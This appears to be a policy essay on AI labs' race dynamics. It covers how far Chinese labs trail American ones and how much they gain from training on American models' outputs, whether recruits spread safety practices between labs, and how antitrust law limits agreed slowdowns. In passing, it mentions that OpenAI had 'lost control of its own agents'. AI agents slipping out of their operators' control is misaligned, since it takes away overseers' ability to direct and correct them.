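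ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't train on American models' outputs. The second figure builds on work by the think tank IFP. The top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, and past trends suggest that this alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that training on American models' outputs recovers about half of that.

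If American labs then kept each new model to themselves for six more months, Chinese labs would have to wait six more months to learn from it, so the true gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power would shrink American labs' lead, but less than one might expect. If 16 times the computing power gives a 13-month lead, each doubling adds about three and a quarter months. On this rough calculation, American labs could use half as much computing power and still expect a lead of almost ten months, before accounting for any catching up Chinese labs do by learning from American models.

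In this account, an American slowdown would slow Chinese labs by leaving them less to copy, whatever they believed about American intentions. The effect would weaken as American labs got better at preventing imitation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests it has cut the data others extract from its models by 90 to 99%. If that lasts, Chinese labs will fall further behind, but their speed will also depend less on American labs, so an American slowdown will do less to slow them.

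ChinaTalk's estimates are uncertain for other reasons too. The author would add two months to the American lead to allow for the time labs hold models back before release. Evidence on imitation is also scarce. A follower loses its advantage if it catches up, so the argument applies better to a moderate slowdown than to a long one.

### Do recruits spread good practice?

Amodei argues that one lab's restraint can influence other labs without any agreement. In the second essay, he says many people have joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He writes that once a few have done so, the other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice.

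Researchers who refuse jobs over safety could plausibly influence labs, because labs compete fiercely for researchers and turning down an enormous salary is a more believable signal than answering a survey. Such refusals also give a lab a reason to adopt a safety practice even if it doesn't expect its rivals to follow, since the practice helps it recruit.

But Amodei doesn't say which practices spread this way, which companies adopted them or when. He also can't see how his rivals make decisions, and his recruits' explanations aren't independent evidence, because he asked for them. thezvi adds that candidates may praise a practice to show that they would fit in at Anthropic, and rivals would then overestimate how much it matters to recruits.

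The best candidate for such a practice is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. Other leading companies followed with their own versions, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) reports that by December 2024, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also published fairly detailed frameworks, and sixteen companies had announced that they would have something similar by the next international AI summit. The summit deadline suggests a different cause, since governments had been asking for such policies at their summits. A company could have adopted one to satisfy them without having lost any recruits.

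Recruits also can't explain the fastest imitation on record, when OpenAI matched the promise of embedded evaluators within a day. Altman was answering a rival's public challenge, and his company had just lost control of its own agents.

If labs copy Anthropic, they may also copy its retreats. Anthropic promised in 2023 to define the safeguards for each level of risk before its models reached the level below, and Obsolete found in 2025 that it had dropped this promise by the time it released Claude Opus 4. A good test of Amodei's theory would compare how often candidates turned down each lab's offers, and why, with when that lab changed its policies. Labs could give this information to an outside researcher.

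### Why labs can't simply agree to slow down

If Amodei and Altman privately agreed to delay new models, they might be breaking the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Such a deal would look much like an agreement to limit output, which courts usually condemn without considering its benefits. Companies that violate the law can have to pay three times the damage they cause, and executives can go to prison.

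Safety is hard to use as a defence in antitrust cases. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that they had banned competitive bidding because it would lead to cheap and dangerous designs. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was harmful, and held that such arguments should be made to Congress. No court appears to have ruled on a safety pause by AI labs. Judges would probably be more lenient towards a shared testing standard than towards an agreement to stop training.

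The law is much more lenient toward companies that act separately. If Anthropic announces a delay and OpenAI reads about it and decides on its own to delay too, they haven't made an agreement, even if each hoped the other would respond. Competitors are also allowed to lobby the government together, even for a law that would restrict competition. This may be partly why the July signatories addressed the US government and Amodei addressed Congress.

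Public statements can also create antitrust risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Valassis, which printed advertising inserts for newspapers. Its chief executive had used a conference call with analysts to describe the terms on which he would end a price war with his only real competitor. The commission treated this as an invitation to collude, although the competitor never accepted.

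A chief executive who announced that his lab would stop training on 1 March if its rivals did too might run a similar risk. But labs that want to stop together need a date or capability level that each expects the others to act on. Vague essays are legally safer but much less useful for this. Pachocki named no first limit or date, and Altman and Brockman set no threshold, perhaps on legal advice or because nobody knows yet where the limit should be. Labs with a specific plan could show it to the Justice Department, which reviews proposed agreements and tells companies whether it would challenge them.
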